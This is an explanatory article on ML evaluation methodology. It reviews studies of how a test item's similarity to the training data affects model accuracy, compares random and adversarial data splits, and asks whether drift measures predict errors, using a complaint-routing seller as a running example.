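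Next they compared RoBERTa-large's accuracy on test items whose nearest training example had the same label with its accuracy on items whose nearest training example had a different label. Within each group, they also ranked items by their average cosine similarity to the five nearest training examples and compared accuracy on the lowest 30% and the highest 30%. This table gives the percentage of items answered correctly, and its last two columns show the lowest and highest 30% of the different-label group.

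| Dataset | Copying the nearest label | Model: same-label neighbour | Model: different-label neighbour | Different label, least similar 30% | Different label, most similar 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 89.8 | 98.4 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 65.5 |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 81.1 | 97.1 | 83.2 | 81.9 | 83.9 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 78.9 | 98.7 | 88.6 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
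| IMDb (sentiment of film reviews) | 72.8 | 96.9 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 92.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrase or not) | 62.7 | 91.6 | 83.8 | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| WinoGrande (who is meant) | 51.8 | 78.2 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 77.2 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another) | 45.9 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 89.4 | 86.4 |
| ANLI (the same task, written to fool models) | 35.3 | 62.6 | 54.5 | 60.3 | 49.2 |

On seven of the eight datasets, the model did worse when the nearest neighbour had a different label. The gap was 29 points on AG News and 10 on SST-2. On WinoGrande, the exception, the model did better by less than half a point. Kambhatla and colleagues think similarity in meaning matters less for WinoGrande's kind of reasoning. For example, the nearest neighbour of one puzzle, in which a woman borrows a friend's deodorant, is another puzzle about borrowing deodorant, but the shared subject doesn't help to work out which woman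 the blank refers to.

A test item's similarity to its nearest training examples matters much less than whether the nearest one has the right label. Among items with a same-label neighbour, models did better on the most similar 30% than on the least similar 30% in every dataset, but typically by only about 2 points. On AG News the difference was 0.35 points.

When a test item's nearest training example had a different label, accuracy was often lower on items more similar to the training data. On MNLI, accuracy was 89.4% on the least similar items and 86.4% on the most similar. Each group has about 1,600 items, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On ANLI the gap was 11 points, with about 600 items in each group. MRPC, WinoGrande and AG News show the same pattern, though the WinoGrande gap is only 2 points, with fewer than 200 items in each group. The three sentiment datasets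 don't show it. One of them, SST-2, has only about 55 items in each group, so a single mistake changes a group's accuracy by almost 2 points.

The likely reason is that a similar training example with a different label misleads the model. Suppose a training complaint reads, "My kettle arrived with a cracked lid", and is labelled delivery. A test complaint reads, "My kettle has a cracked lid", and belongs to defects. A model that has learned to label cracked kettle lids as delivery will get it wrong. If the training data contained nothing about kettle lids, the model would have to rely on what it had learned about damage in general, and might well get it right. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest that the model over-generalises in this way from the nearest training example. This would also fit the false alarms on texts about protein interactions.

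Label noise may also account for part of the lower accuracy. When two nearly identical texts have different labels, they may lie on the border between the labels, or one of the labels may be a mistake. Kambhatla and colleagues checked by hand 100 test items whose nearest neighbour had a different label, 20 from each of five datasets. They sorted them into cases where the texts weren't really similar, cases where the texts were similar but the task called for different answers, and cases where at least one label was ambiguous or wrong. Most were in the last group. In one pair, both articles reported that the chip maker Intel had doubled its dividend and expanded its share buyback programme, but the test article was labelled "business" and the training article "science and technology". A model that answers "science and technology" for the test article is marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

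The seller can use the same comparison to look for doubtful labels in the test set by rereading the complaints whose nearest training example went to another department. It can't predict which new messages the model will get wrong, because the seller would need to know each message's correct department to make the comparison.

### What happens with larger models

RoBERTa-large has 354 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and BERT has fewer. Today's open models typically have billions. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted test problems by distance for two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned both by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates solutions and training rewards the ones that reach the right answer.

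Instead of using an ordinary training set, they made a deliberately narrow one. From a pool of 44,785 problems they embedded every problem, grouped the embeddings into three clusters, and took the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster. They then ranked the remaining problems by cosine distance from the average embedding of those 2,000, cut the ranking into fifths and drew 80 test problems from each. The table gives the change in accuracy from the model before RL to the model after it, in percentage points:

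| Model | Nearest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The gain shrank at every step in both models, and in the farthest fifth both did worse than before training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training gave the models brittle habits that harm them on unfamiliar problems. The steady decline is better evidence than the losses in the farthest fifth, which were a net two problems out of 80 (2.5 points) in one model and three (3.75 points) in the other. Because the figures are changes from each model's score before fine-tuning, they show that fine-tuning helped less on distant problems, but not that the models scored lowest there.

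Whether a near-copy in the training data helps may also depend on the training method. Chen and colleagues tested the extreme case by training models on the test problems themselves. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger model scored 74.0% after RL on the test problems and also 74.0% after RL on the ordinary training problems. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given solutions, it scored 64.2% after training on the test problems and 42.0% after training on worked solutions to the training problems. Both supervised scores were below the original model's 68.8%, but training on exact copies still gave a score 22.2 points higher than training on the ordinary problems, whereas with RL it made no difference. The results for BERT, BART and RoBERTa, which all learned from given answers, may therefore overstate how much an RL-trained model benefits from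 similar examples.

Another way to measure the benefit of similar training examples is to delete them and retrain. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) did this with models fine-tuned on synthetic examples to write code with private software libraries. Removing the training examples most similar to the test problems gave almost the same performance as removing an equal number at random, however much data was left, so the gains from fine-tuning did not depend on those close matches. Even before any were removed, at most 1.15% of the training examples called for exactly the same set of library functions as any test problem.

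Distance from the training data can change what a fine-tuned model has learned to do, as well as how often it is right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, fine-tuned ten open models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories not in the training set. The correlation between the models' estimates and their real accuracy was 0.04 before fine-tuning and 0.73 afterwards.

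A model could produce good estimates by learning which kinds of question it tends to get right. It could also just detect how strongly it favours one answer over the others, which Yax and colleagues measure as

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88, but its chance of being right is only 1%.

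To see which of the two the estimates followed, Yax and colleagues measured the average cosine distance from each of 38,581 test questions to its 100 nearest training questions. The estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy on questions similar to the training data, and closer to its consistency on less similar ones. The correlation between distance and this shift toward consistency was 0.49. For example, estimates from models trained on arithmetic followed their true accuracy on new arithmetic questions but their consistency on science and medicine questions. If the seller trained the routing model this way to flag its own doubtful answers, the model might miss confident mistakes on the least familiar complaints.

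The analysis pools questions from all the datasets, so part of the correlation may come from differences between arithmetic and the other subjects rather than from distance itself. It also compares two errors: the gap between the estimate and true accuracy, and the gap between the estimate and consistency. True accuracy and consistency are often close when a model is good at the task, so an estimate can move closer to consistency without becoming much less accurate.

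## What happens when training and test data are divided to be as different as possible?

The seller could pool all 10,000 complaints again instead of sorting the finished test set. They would then divide the pool so that the test set is as unlike the training set as possible, and train a new model on the rest. Researchers often call this an adversarial split. In published studies, scores range from about the same as under a random split to more than 50 points lower. The difference depends heavily on how researchers choose the test items, and they disagree about what the lower score estimates.

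### Holding out a neighbourhood

One aim is to make the Wasserstein distance between the two sets as large as possible. There are far too many possible test sets to compare them all, and nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best one. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, use an approximation:

1. Build an index of the Wasserstein distances between items, so that any item's nearest neighbours are quick to find.
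2. Pick one item at random.
3. Put its nearest neighbours in the test set, up to the size wanted.
4. Train a model on everything else and test it.
5. Repeat with other random starting items and average the results.

If the seller randomly picks a complaint about a leaking kettle, most complaints about leaks will go into the test set, and the new model will see few of them in training. These splits are harder than random ones but rarely the hardest possible, because the pick could also land in the middle of the data.

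Søgaard and colleagues tried the method on seven tasks. They compared it with a random split, with a split that held out the longest 10% of sentences, and with new samples from similar sources, such as articles from another news agency or tweets from a later day. For most tasks they reported the share of a random guesser's errors that the model avoids:

error reduction = (p_model − p_guess) / (1 − p_guess)

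A model that is right 90% of the time on a task where guessing is right 50% of the time scores 0.8. For headlines, the baseline is copying the article's first sentence instead of guessing.

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences held out | Wasserstein split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Recognising which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
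| Detecting two swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Sorting news by topic | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Rating translations (average error, so lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

The Wasserstein split gave worse results than the random split on every task, and on the emoji task the model did worse than guessing. Holding out long sentences was less reliable, since long tweets and headlines were easier than average. None of these systems was a fine-tuned language model. When Søgaard and colleagues used BERT, they trained only a simple classifier on its fixed representations.

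### Holding out what looks rare

Godbole and Jia did fine-tune language models. Their test sets contain the items that GPT-2, an early language model, finds least probable. The score of a text x is its total log-likelihood:

s(x) = Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

To calculate each item's score, they randomly split the dataset into three parts, fine-tune GPT-2 on two of them and score the third. They repeat this until every part has been scored, so no item is scored by a model that trained on it. The lowest-scoring items become the test set. Unlike the items in a neighbourhood, these need not resemble each other. The seller's kettle poem might end up next to a complaint full of legal jargon.

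Longer texts tend to have lower total probability, because each extra token can only reduce it. Godbole and Jia therefore also made a version that groups items by length and puts the least likely ones from each group in the test set. Splitting by perplexity, which divides by length, over-corrected and put short items in the test set.

The method was applied to three datasets. In Spider, a model turns a question into a database query. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in BoolQ, it answers yes/no questions about a passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from T5-base on Spider and ELECTRA-large on the other two. In the reversed split, the model trains on the rare-looking items and is tested on the common-looking ones.

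| Dataset | Random split | Rare-looking items held out | The same, controlling for length | Reversed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 78.6 | 66.0 | 71.3 | 83.9 |
| SNLI | 91.0 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 96.7 |
| BoolQ | 85.5 | 82.6 | 82.1 | 85.8 |

The reversed split swaps the two kinds of text between the training and test sets, yet the models did at least as well on it as on a random split. A difference between training and test data is therefore not enough to lower the score, and it also matters whether the rare text is in the training set or the test set.

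Rare-looking items may simply be harder. Spider's creators rated each query's difficulty, and in one version of the split, which used GPT-2 without fine-tuning it, the share rated "extra hard" rose from 16% to 25%. Godbole and Jia calculated that the change in the mix of ratings alone would lower T5-base's score from 80.6% on the random split to 77.2%. Its actual score was 64.8%, so rated difficulty accounts for about 3 of the 16 points lost. On SNLI, human accuracy also fell, from 88.7% to 83.6%, so some of the held-out items are probably ambiguous or mislabelled. ELECTRA-large's accuracy fell by 8.4 points, from above the human score to slightly below it.

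### Holding out clusters of hidden states

A third method finds the test items with the model's own hidden states. Suppose the seller fine-tunes the routing model on the pool, takes its hidden state for each complaint, and runs k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters around central points. The clusters come without names, but a person reading them might describe them like this:

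| Cluster | Defects | Delivery | Billing | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances that stopped working | 3,400 | 100 | 50 | 250 | 3,800 |
| Late or missing parcels | 150 | 2,200 | 150 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Double charges and refunds | 50 | 150 | 1,050 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Leaks and sparks | 900 | 250 | 100 | 200 | 1,450 |
| Cracked on arrival | 350 | 280 | 20 | 10 | 660 |
| Recalled products | 150 | 20 | 130 | 40 | 340 |
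| **All complaints** | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The seller wants a test set of 1,000 complaints with the same mix of labels as the whole pool: 500 defects, 300 delivery, 150 billing and 50 safety. The last two clusters together have these counts. If they become the test set, the new model trains on the other four clusters and then has to route complaints about cracked and recalled products.

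Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, automate this in two ways. Both methods put 10% of the data in the test set and keep the same mix of labels in the training and test sets, so that a difference in labels can't explain a drop in performance. The number of clusters ranges from 3 to 50 in both.

Subset-Sum-Split looks for clusters whose label counts add up to the target, wherever those clusters lie. Closest-Split starts with the cluster farthest from all the others and adds neighbouring clusters as long as they fit within the target. It then fills the remaining places in the test set with individual items near the test clusters' centres, so the whole test set comes from one region.

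Züfle and colleagues tested four small models related to BERT on two datasets of social media posts labelled for hate speech. On the Reddit dataset, all four had an F1 of about 82% for the hateful posts under a random split. Under Closest-Split, F1 was mostly between 0 and 25%. On HateXplain, which has three labels, F1 averaged over the labels fell by about 36 points, to the level of random guessing or below. Subset-Sum-Split caused smaller drops that varied more from one clustering to the next. A split made with one model's hidden states was also hard for the other three, although each model usually did slightly worse on the split made with its own hidden states.

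The splits were this hard only when the hidden states came from a fine-tuned model. This is probably because fine-tuning separates posts with different labels, so a test region that must contain every label in the right proportions has to come from where the labels still mix. In a RoBERTa split that Züfle and colleagues plotted, the test set was a mixed cluster between the normal posts and the hateful ones. Similarly, the seller's "cracked on arrival" cluster would contain the message about the cracked lever, which even an experienced clerk finds hard to route. Closest-Split therefore probably selects borderline items as well as unfamiliar ones.

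### Keeping similar items on one side

In biology, researchers usually split data this way to stop near-copies from inflating the score. Proteins with a common ancestor often have similar sequences and do similar jobs. *SpanSeq* (Ferrer Florensa, Almagro Armenteros et al., 2024) describes a tool that keeps related proteins, genes or whole genomes on the same side of the split. The tool estimates how similar two sequences are from the short stretches of letters they share, and puts any two above a similarity threshold in the same cluster. If A and C both resemble B, all three end up together. It then assigns whole clusters to parts of roughly equal size.

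Ferrer Florensa and colleagues retrained DeepLoc, a network that predicts where in a cell a protein belongs, on parts of a set of 19,171 proteins. Its best validation scores, on a correlation measure where 1 is perfect, were 0.60 to 0.64 when SpanSeq divided the set, 0.64 to 0.69 when the division was random, and 0.72 to 0.75 when they deliberately spread related proteins across the parts.

The random split also hid overfitting. With SpanSeq, the validation score peaked after 105 to 165 passes through the training data and then declined, so the researchers knew when to stop training. With the random split, the score peaked later, after 193 to 780 passes, probably because memorising the training proteins kept improving the score on related proteins in the validation set.

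The seller could also train on all the complaints and find test data elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues built the BOSS benchmark (2023) this way, choosing whole external datasets with low similarity to the training data. The drawback is that another company's complaints may follow a different labelling rule.

Outlier clusters have recently appeared in tests of personalised models. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, trained a network that reads a profile of a user and generates a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which tailors a language model to that user. To find test users unlike the training users, they embedded every profile, clustered the embeddings and gave each cluster the score

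average distance to the other clusters / (1 + number of users in the cluster)

Small, isolated clusters score highest, and these went into the test set whole where they fitted.

Outlier users were not clearly harder to test on than randomly chosen users. With a base model of 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on the classification tasks was 58.0% for random users and 58.1% for outliers. Without any adapter, the base model scored 50.5% and 53.2%, so the outliers were easier for it, and the gain from the generated adapters shrank from 7.5 points to 4.9. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 56.5% for random users to 53.3% for outliers.

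Results from a comparison method in the same paper suggest that distance from the training users explains only part of such changes. The method trains a separate adapter on each test user's own history, without using data from the training users. With the larger model, its accuracy still fell from 56.8% on random users to 52.8% on outlier users, so the outlier users seem to differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

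### What the score is an estimate of

In 2019, Gorman and Bedrick found that the ranking of eight part-of-speech taggers depended on the split, and they recommended random splits. Søgaard and colleagues replied that users care about new text, on which a random split overstates performance. Their results on new samples support this, since the random split overestimated performance on all seven tasks. The Wasserstein split gave an estimate closer to performance on the new sample for five of them.

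The Wasserstein split was still a poor guide to how much performance would drop on new data. On four tasks, even this split overestimated performance. In detecting swapped words, for example, the error reduction was 0.81 on the random split, 0.71 on the Wasserstein split and 0.45 on sentences from a new collection of books. On the other three tasks, the Wasserstein split underestimated performance. Søgaard and colleagues therefore prefer several independently collected test sets, and recommend biased splits only when collecting such sets is impossible.

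New text can differ from an old collection in ways that distances within the collection don't reveal. In the headline data, the spelling "US" gradually replaced "U.S.". On headlines from 2004, a model trained on headlines from 1999–2003 scored 0.208 on a measure of word-pair overlap with the real headline, while one trained on a similar number from 1994–1998 scored 0.161. If the seller is mainly worried about this kind of drift, holding out the most recent complaints tests for it more directly than holding out the strangest ones. Dhar and colleagues list such chronological splits among the safeguards researchers have suggested.

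The main objection to adversarial splits is that they measure performance in a situation that may never arise. Züfle and colleagues accept that this applies to their own method. They recommend it for research but warn that it probably understates real performance.

One experiment set aside a random 10% of HateXplain before splitting the rest. Models trained on the Closest-Split training data failed on the Closest-Split test set, but did about as well on the randomly chosen posts as models trained on a random split. The two results are compatible. If the held-out region makes up a tenth of ordinary messages, a model that loses 36 points of accuracy there and none elsewhere loses only 3.6 points overall.

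An adversarial split also removes training examples the model needs. If every complaint about gas hobs goes into the test set, the new model cannot learn the seller's rule for them, and its errors reflect a gap that the seller created. The model the seller eventually deploys could train on all 10,000 complaints and would not have this gap. Godbole and Jia reduced the problem on Spider by swapping items until every building block of a test query also appeared in training. They still could not guarantee that the training set covered every skill the test set required.

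The largest direct comparison of the two kinds of split comes from a different task. Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, had models divide words into meaningful parts, such as "avocado" and "s", in 19 languages. They first set aside some words to play the role of new data, choosing them either at random or to be as different as possible from the rest. Then they divided the remaining words into training and evaluation sets, again in both ways. These are the average F1 scores of their best model, a conditional random field (CRF), which is a statistical method for labelling sequences:

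| New words | Split of the remaining words | F1 on the evaluation set | F1 on the new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random | Adversarial | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| As different as possible | Random | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| As different as possible | Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.59 |

When the new words were a random sample, the random split predicted the score on them exactly. When the new words were very different, the random split overestimated the score by 0.15, and the adversarial split overestimated it by 0.08. The better predictor therefore depended on how the new words were chosen, and in practice the seller can't know that for certain.

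Training on the random split gave a better model in both cases. On the very different words, that model scored 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the model trained on the adversarial split, even though the two training sets were about the same size. This fits the objection that an adversarial split removes useful examples.

Much of the apparent conflict with Søgaard and colleagues comes from different definitions of new data. That team took its new samples from other sources or later dates, while Liu and Dorr took theirs from the same word lists as the training data. According to Dhar and colleagues, the submission checklists of two major research venues, ACL and NeurIPS, have items on the details of the split, but not on whether it should be random or adversarial.

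### Whether the best model stays the best

Often the seller only needs to know which of two models to use. An overestimate does no harm if it is the same for both, but it may not be. When Søgaard and colleagues removed the final layer of their part-of-speech tagger, its score on the random split fell from 0.962 to 0.952, while its score on new articles rose from 0.927 to 0.930. Anyone choosing by the random split would have picked the version that did worse on new articles. They did not report which version scored higher on the Wasserstein split.

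Liu and Dorr measured how often four models ranked in the same order on the evaluation set and on the new words, ignoring swaps between nearly tied models. For randomly chosen new words, the order matched in 91.5% of cases with random splits and 90.3% with adversarial splits. For very different new words, the figures were 78.7% and 75.8%. Random splits had a small advantage, and the CRF usually ranked first under both. The other three models were neural networks trained from scratch, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuned language models.

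Any single split can also mislead by chance, especially with little data. In *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation*, Liu and Prud'hommeaux (2022) drew 50 random datasets of each size they tested and split each dataset five times. They recommend this kind of repeated sampling before concluding that one model is better than another.

Fine-tuned models have mostly ranked in the same order on a harder split as on a random one. Godbole and Jia tested four models on Spider and found the same order on the random split and on all eight versions of the likelihood split, except that the top two tied on one version. On SNLI, RoBERTa-large and ELECTRA-base both scored 90.5% on the random split, but when the rare-looking items were held out for testing, RoBERTa-large scored 82.4% and ELECTRA-base scored 80.1%.

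The personalised models are a partial exception. On writing tasks with random users, the generated adapters of Tan and colleagues were the best method for the 7-billion-parameter model. They scored 0.244 on a measure of overlap with the user's own text, compared with 0.224 for putting the user's full history in the prompt. For outlier users, the adapters lost this clear lead, scoring 0.243 to the full history's 0.246. That difference is too small to show that using the full history is better for unusual users.

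## How well does a similarity score predict a model's errors?

The seller might want to use the similarity score to choose which complaints clerks check by hand, starting with those least like the training data, and to estimate the model's accuracy on the rival's complaints before anyone labels them. A gap in average accuracy between more and less similar complaints isn't enough for either purpose. Suppose the model routes 92% of the more similar half of the 2,000 test complaints correctly and 88% of the less similar half. It then makes 80 errors in the first half and 120 in the second. Checking the less similar half would catch 60% of the errors, but checking 1,000 complaints at random would catch about 50%.

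### Picking out the items a model gets wrong

Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, found that a test item's similarity to the fine-tuning or pretraining data did not correlate with whether a fine-tuned model got the item right. The model was T5 3B, which has 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They sampled 250 items from each task and used general embeddings to measure each item's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the fine-tuning examples and in the pretraining data, a web collection of 365 million documents.

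This rules out a strong relation, but not a weak one. If a model is right about 90% of the time and we split 250 items into a more similar and a less similar half, the difference in accuracy between the halves has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. Pooling five such tasks only reduces the margin to about 3 points, so the gaps of 2 or 3 points that Kambhatla and colleagues found on similar tasks could easily go unnoticed. The help from close examples with the right label may also partly cancel out the harm from those with the wrong label.

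Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) used far more test items in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* and did find a relation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, training it on one product category or one year and testing it on other categories or later years. They also fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on sentence pairs from new sources.

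They tried three measures of how an item differs from the training data:

- Vocabulary drift is high when the item's content words (mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) are rare in the training data. For n content words w, it is −(1/n) · Σ log P_train(w), where P_train(w) is the word's share of all content words in the training data.
- Structural drift does the same for grammar. It measures how surprising each word's part of speech is, given the parts of speech of the four words before it.
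- Semantic drift is high when familiar words have unfamiliar meanings. It compares a word's embeddings in the item with its embeddings in the training data. "Charge", for example, means one thing in a complaint about a cordless kettle and another in a complaint about a bank.

For each measure, Chang and colleagues fitted a formula that turns drift into the probability that the model gets an item right. They fitted it only on labelled items from the same domain as the training data, because a company often has no other labelled items.

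The formula was judged by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), a measure of ranking. For a randomly chosen pair of items, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the AUC is the probability that the formula rates the first as more likely to be right, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example of the two halves, the correctly routed complaint is in the more similar half and the error is in the less similar half for 31% of such pairs. Both are in the same half for another 50%, which count as ties, so the AUC is 0.31 + 0.25 = 0.56.

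The results on new domains were:

| Measure | Other product categories | Later years | New sources of sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance, RoBERTa before fine-tuning | 0.558 | 0.559 | 0.508 |
| Vocabulary drift | 0.570 | 0.571 | 0.500 |
| Structural drift | 0.575 | 0.581 | 0.531 |
| Semantic drift | 0.591 | 0.586 | 0.521 |
| All three kinds of drift together | 0.601 | 0.596 | 0.531 |
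| Cosine distance, RoBERTa after fine-tuning | 0.822 | 0.834 | 0.683 |

Before fine-tuning, the embeddings gave a ranking that was about as useful for reviews as splitting the complaints into halves was in the example, but almost useless for sentence pairs. The embedding distances are averages over all the training examples, so a nearest-neighbour score might do better or worse.

The fine-tuned model's own embeddings did much better, probably because fine-tuning groups texts by their answers. Doubtful reviews may then lie between the clearly positive and clearly negative ones, so an item's position partly reflects how sure the model is. The formula is fitted to the data, which determines whether it treats distance as making an error more or less likely, so a high AUC doesn't show that the model's errors were on the distant items. The seller could still use such a score to choose which complaints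 a clerk should check.

### Estimating accuracy on a new dataset

To estimate accuracy on the rival's complaints, the seller needs the average probability to be right, not just the order. Chang and colleagues averaged their formula's probabilities over each new dataset and compared the result with the model's real accuracy. They expressed the typical error as a percentage of the error from simply assuming that accuracy would not change:

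| Method | Other product categories | Later years | New sources of sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cosine distance, before fine-tuning | 93.6% | 91.8% | 107.5% |
| All three kinds of drift together | 52.4% | 84.8% | 81.0% |
| Cosine distance, after fine-tuning | 81.9% | 236.7% | 141.9% |

Combining the three kinds of drift cut the typical prediction error for product categories to about 0.8 points. Assuming no change in accuracy would already have given an error of only about 1.5 points, calculated from the average and spread of the changes. Accuracy fell by an average of just 1.04 points on other categories, 0.20 points on later years and 1.83 points on new sources of sentence pairs, and in many cases it rose.

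The embeddings that ranked items best gave some of the worst estimates of accuracy. For example, when a model trained on sentence pairs from telephone conversations was tested on fiction, its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 84.1%. The fine-tuned embeddings ranked items better than the three drift measures did (an AUC of 0.702 against 0.532), but their estimate of the new accuracy was off by 7.2 points, compared with 0.9 points for the drift measures.

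This can happen when a new source shifts every distance by a similar amount. Suppose the rival's complaints all start with a standard greeting that moves them slightly away from the seller's training data. Their order by distance stays the same, so the ranking is as good as before. But the formula was fitted to the seller's own complaints, where greater distance meant more errors, so it gives all the rival's complaints a lower accuracy estimate, even if the greeting has no effect on the model's accuracy.

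Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, compared whole datasets instead of scoring individual items. They took three datasets for each of four tasks, fine-tuned BERT on each dataset, and tested each model on all three datasets for its task. Each of the twelve models had one test set from its own source and two from other sources. Of the four similarity measures, the Wasserstein distance gave the most consistent results. For ten of the twelve models, accuracy tended to be higher on the closer test sets.

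Much of this agreement comes from the test set that matches the training data, which is usually both the closest and the easiest for the model. To predict accuracy on new data, a measure would have to rank the two outside test sets correctly. Random guessing would do this for about six of the twelve models in Pokharel and Agrawal's figures. The closer set by Wasserstein distance had the higher accuracy for only seven models, and the closer set by cosine similarity had the higher accuracy for six, with one tie.

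The scores are also rough, because each one averages the similarities between just 20 training items and 20 test items. The SST-2 training set, which consists of short sentences from film reviews, had a cosine similarity of 0.77 to IMDb, a set of full-length film reviews, but only 0.66 to SST-2's own test set. Length may be part of the reason, since averaging over many words tends to make long texts look alike.

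Some of the accuracies look wrong too. The model trained on IMDb scored 17% on SST-2, where guessing would score about 50%. A model can hardly be wrong that often unless it has learned to tell positive from negative, so the labels may have been reversed in one of the datasets. The other three accuracies between SST-2 and another sentiment dataset range from 16% to 21%. Reversing the labels for all four results would raise the count for Wasserstein distance only from seven to eight.

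The difficulty of a test set can affect a model's accuracy more than its similarity to the training data does. BERT fine-tuned on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, scored 49% on that dataset's test questions and 84% on questions from QASC, a science dataset. When fine-tuned on QASC, it scored 92% on QASC and 48% on CommonsenseQA. CommonsenseQA was harder for BERT whichever dataset it had trained on.

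Yauney and colleagues used an even more varied set of about 15 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a collection built to be difficult. They did not fine-tune the three models they tested on these tasks, so the results concern similarity to pretraining data. They calculated 30 correlations between similarity and performance, one for each of six similarity measures with each of five combinations of model and prompting method. With so many tests, one or two would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they divided the threshold by 30, and none of the correlations passed.

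The stricter threshold makes weak relations very hard to detect. With about 15 tasks, a correlation has to be stronger than roughly 0.7 to pass. The strongest was −0.67, between one model's scores and the KL divergence of word pairs in the task from those in the pretraining data. As expected, the model scored better on more similar tasks. Correlations for the nearest-neighbour cosine were weaker, between −0.26 and 0.14.

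Yauney and colleagues suggest another possible reason for finding so little relationship between similarity and performance. The pretraining collections are so large and varied that every task may be close to something in them, so similarity may vary too little to affect performance. Similarity also can't have a visible effect when a model gets almost everything right or almost everything wrong. They also note that their models had at most about 7 billion parameters and that larger ones might behave differently.

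Small differences in accuracy make any prediction harder, whether or not it uses similarity. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict which items a classifier would get wrong, then ranked 15 groups of items by predicted accuracy. With predictions from Llama 3.1 8B, the average rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.625 for tweets grouped by city and 0.392 for reviews grouped by product category. Accuracy varied more between cities (standard deviation 2.8 points) than between categories (1.5 points). When Rammouz and colleagues added artificial errors to widen the differences in accuracy, the correlation rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

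### Comparing versions of the same task

Similarity predicted performance better when Yauney and colleagues kept the task fixed. They gave Pythia-6.9B 1,000 posts from two online forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science, and asked which forum each post came from. The model's pretraining data was mostly English, so translating the posts into other languages made them less similar to it, and the model did worse. When they translated only part of each post, performance fell gradually as the translated share grew. They saw a similar decline on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

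Even here, the score only separated English from the other languages and could not reliably rank the others. It also did not indicate how hard a task was. When Yauney and colleagues had the model predict whether the same posts were written before or after noon, it did no better than guessing in any language. The English posts were as similar to the pretraining data as before, but their text contained little or nothing that would help with this task.

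For the seller, a comparable test would use several versions of each complaint with the same correct department. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to do this with real edits. It keeps each question about a Wikipedia passage but replaces the passage with earlier or later revisions, grouped by their similarity to the version in the model's training data. The model also answers each question without any passage, to check whether it can answer from its training alone.

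In *Hitting a Moving Target*, a study of programs that detect AI-written text, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) found that similarity between sources tracked performance quite closely. They had several language models rewrite the same scientific abstracts, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to distinguish human sentences from one model's sentences, and then tested it on another model's. Detection rates were almost always above 89% when the training and test sentences came from the same model, but a detector trained on Llama 3.3's sentences caught only 55% of those from gpt-oss-120b.

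Ren and colleagues measured how similar two models' writing was by training a simple classifier to tell the models' sentences apart using general embeddings. A higher error rate indicated more similar writing. Across pairs of models, this error rate correlated at 0.755 with the detection rate of a detector trained on one model's text and tested on the other's, averaged over both directions.

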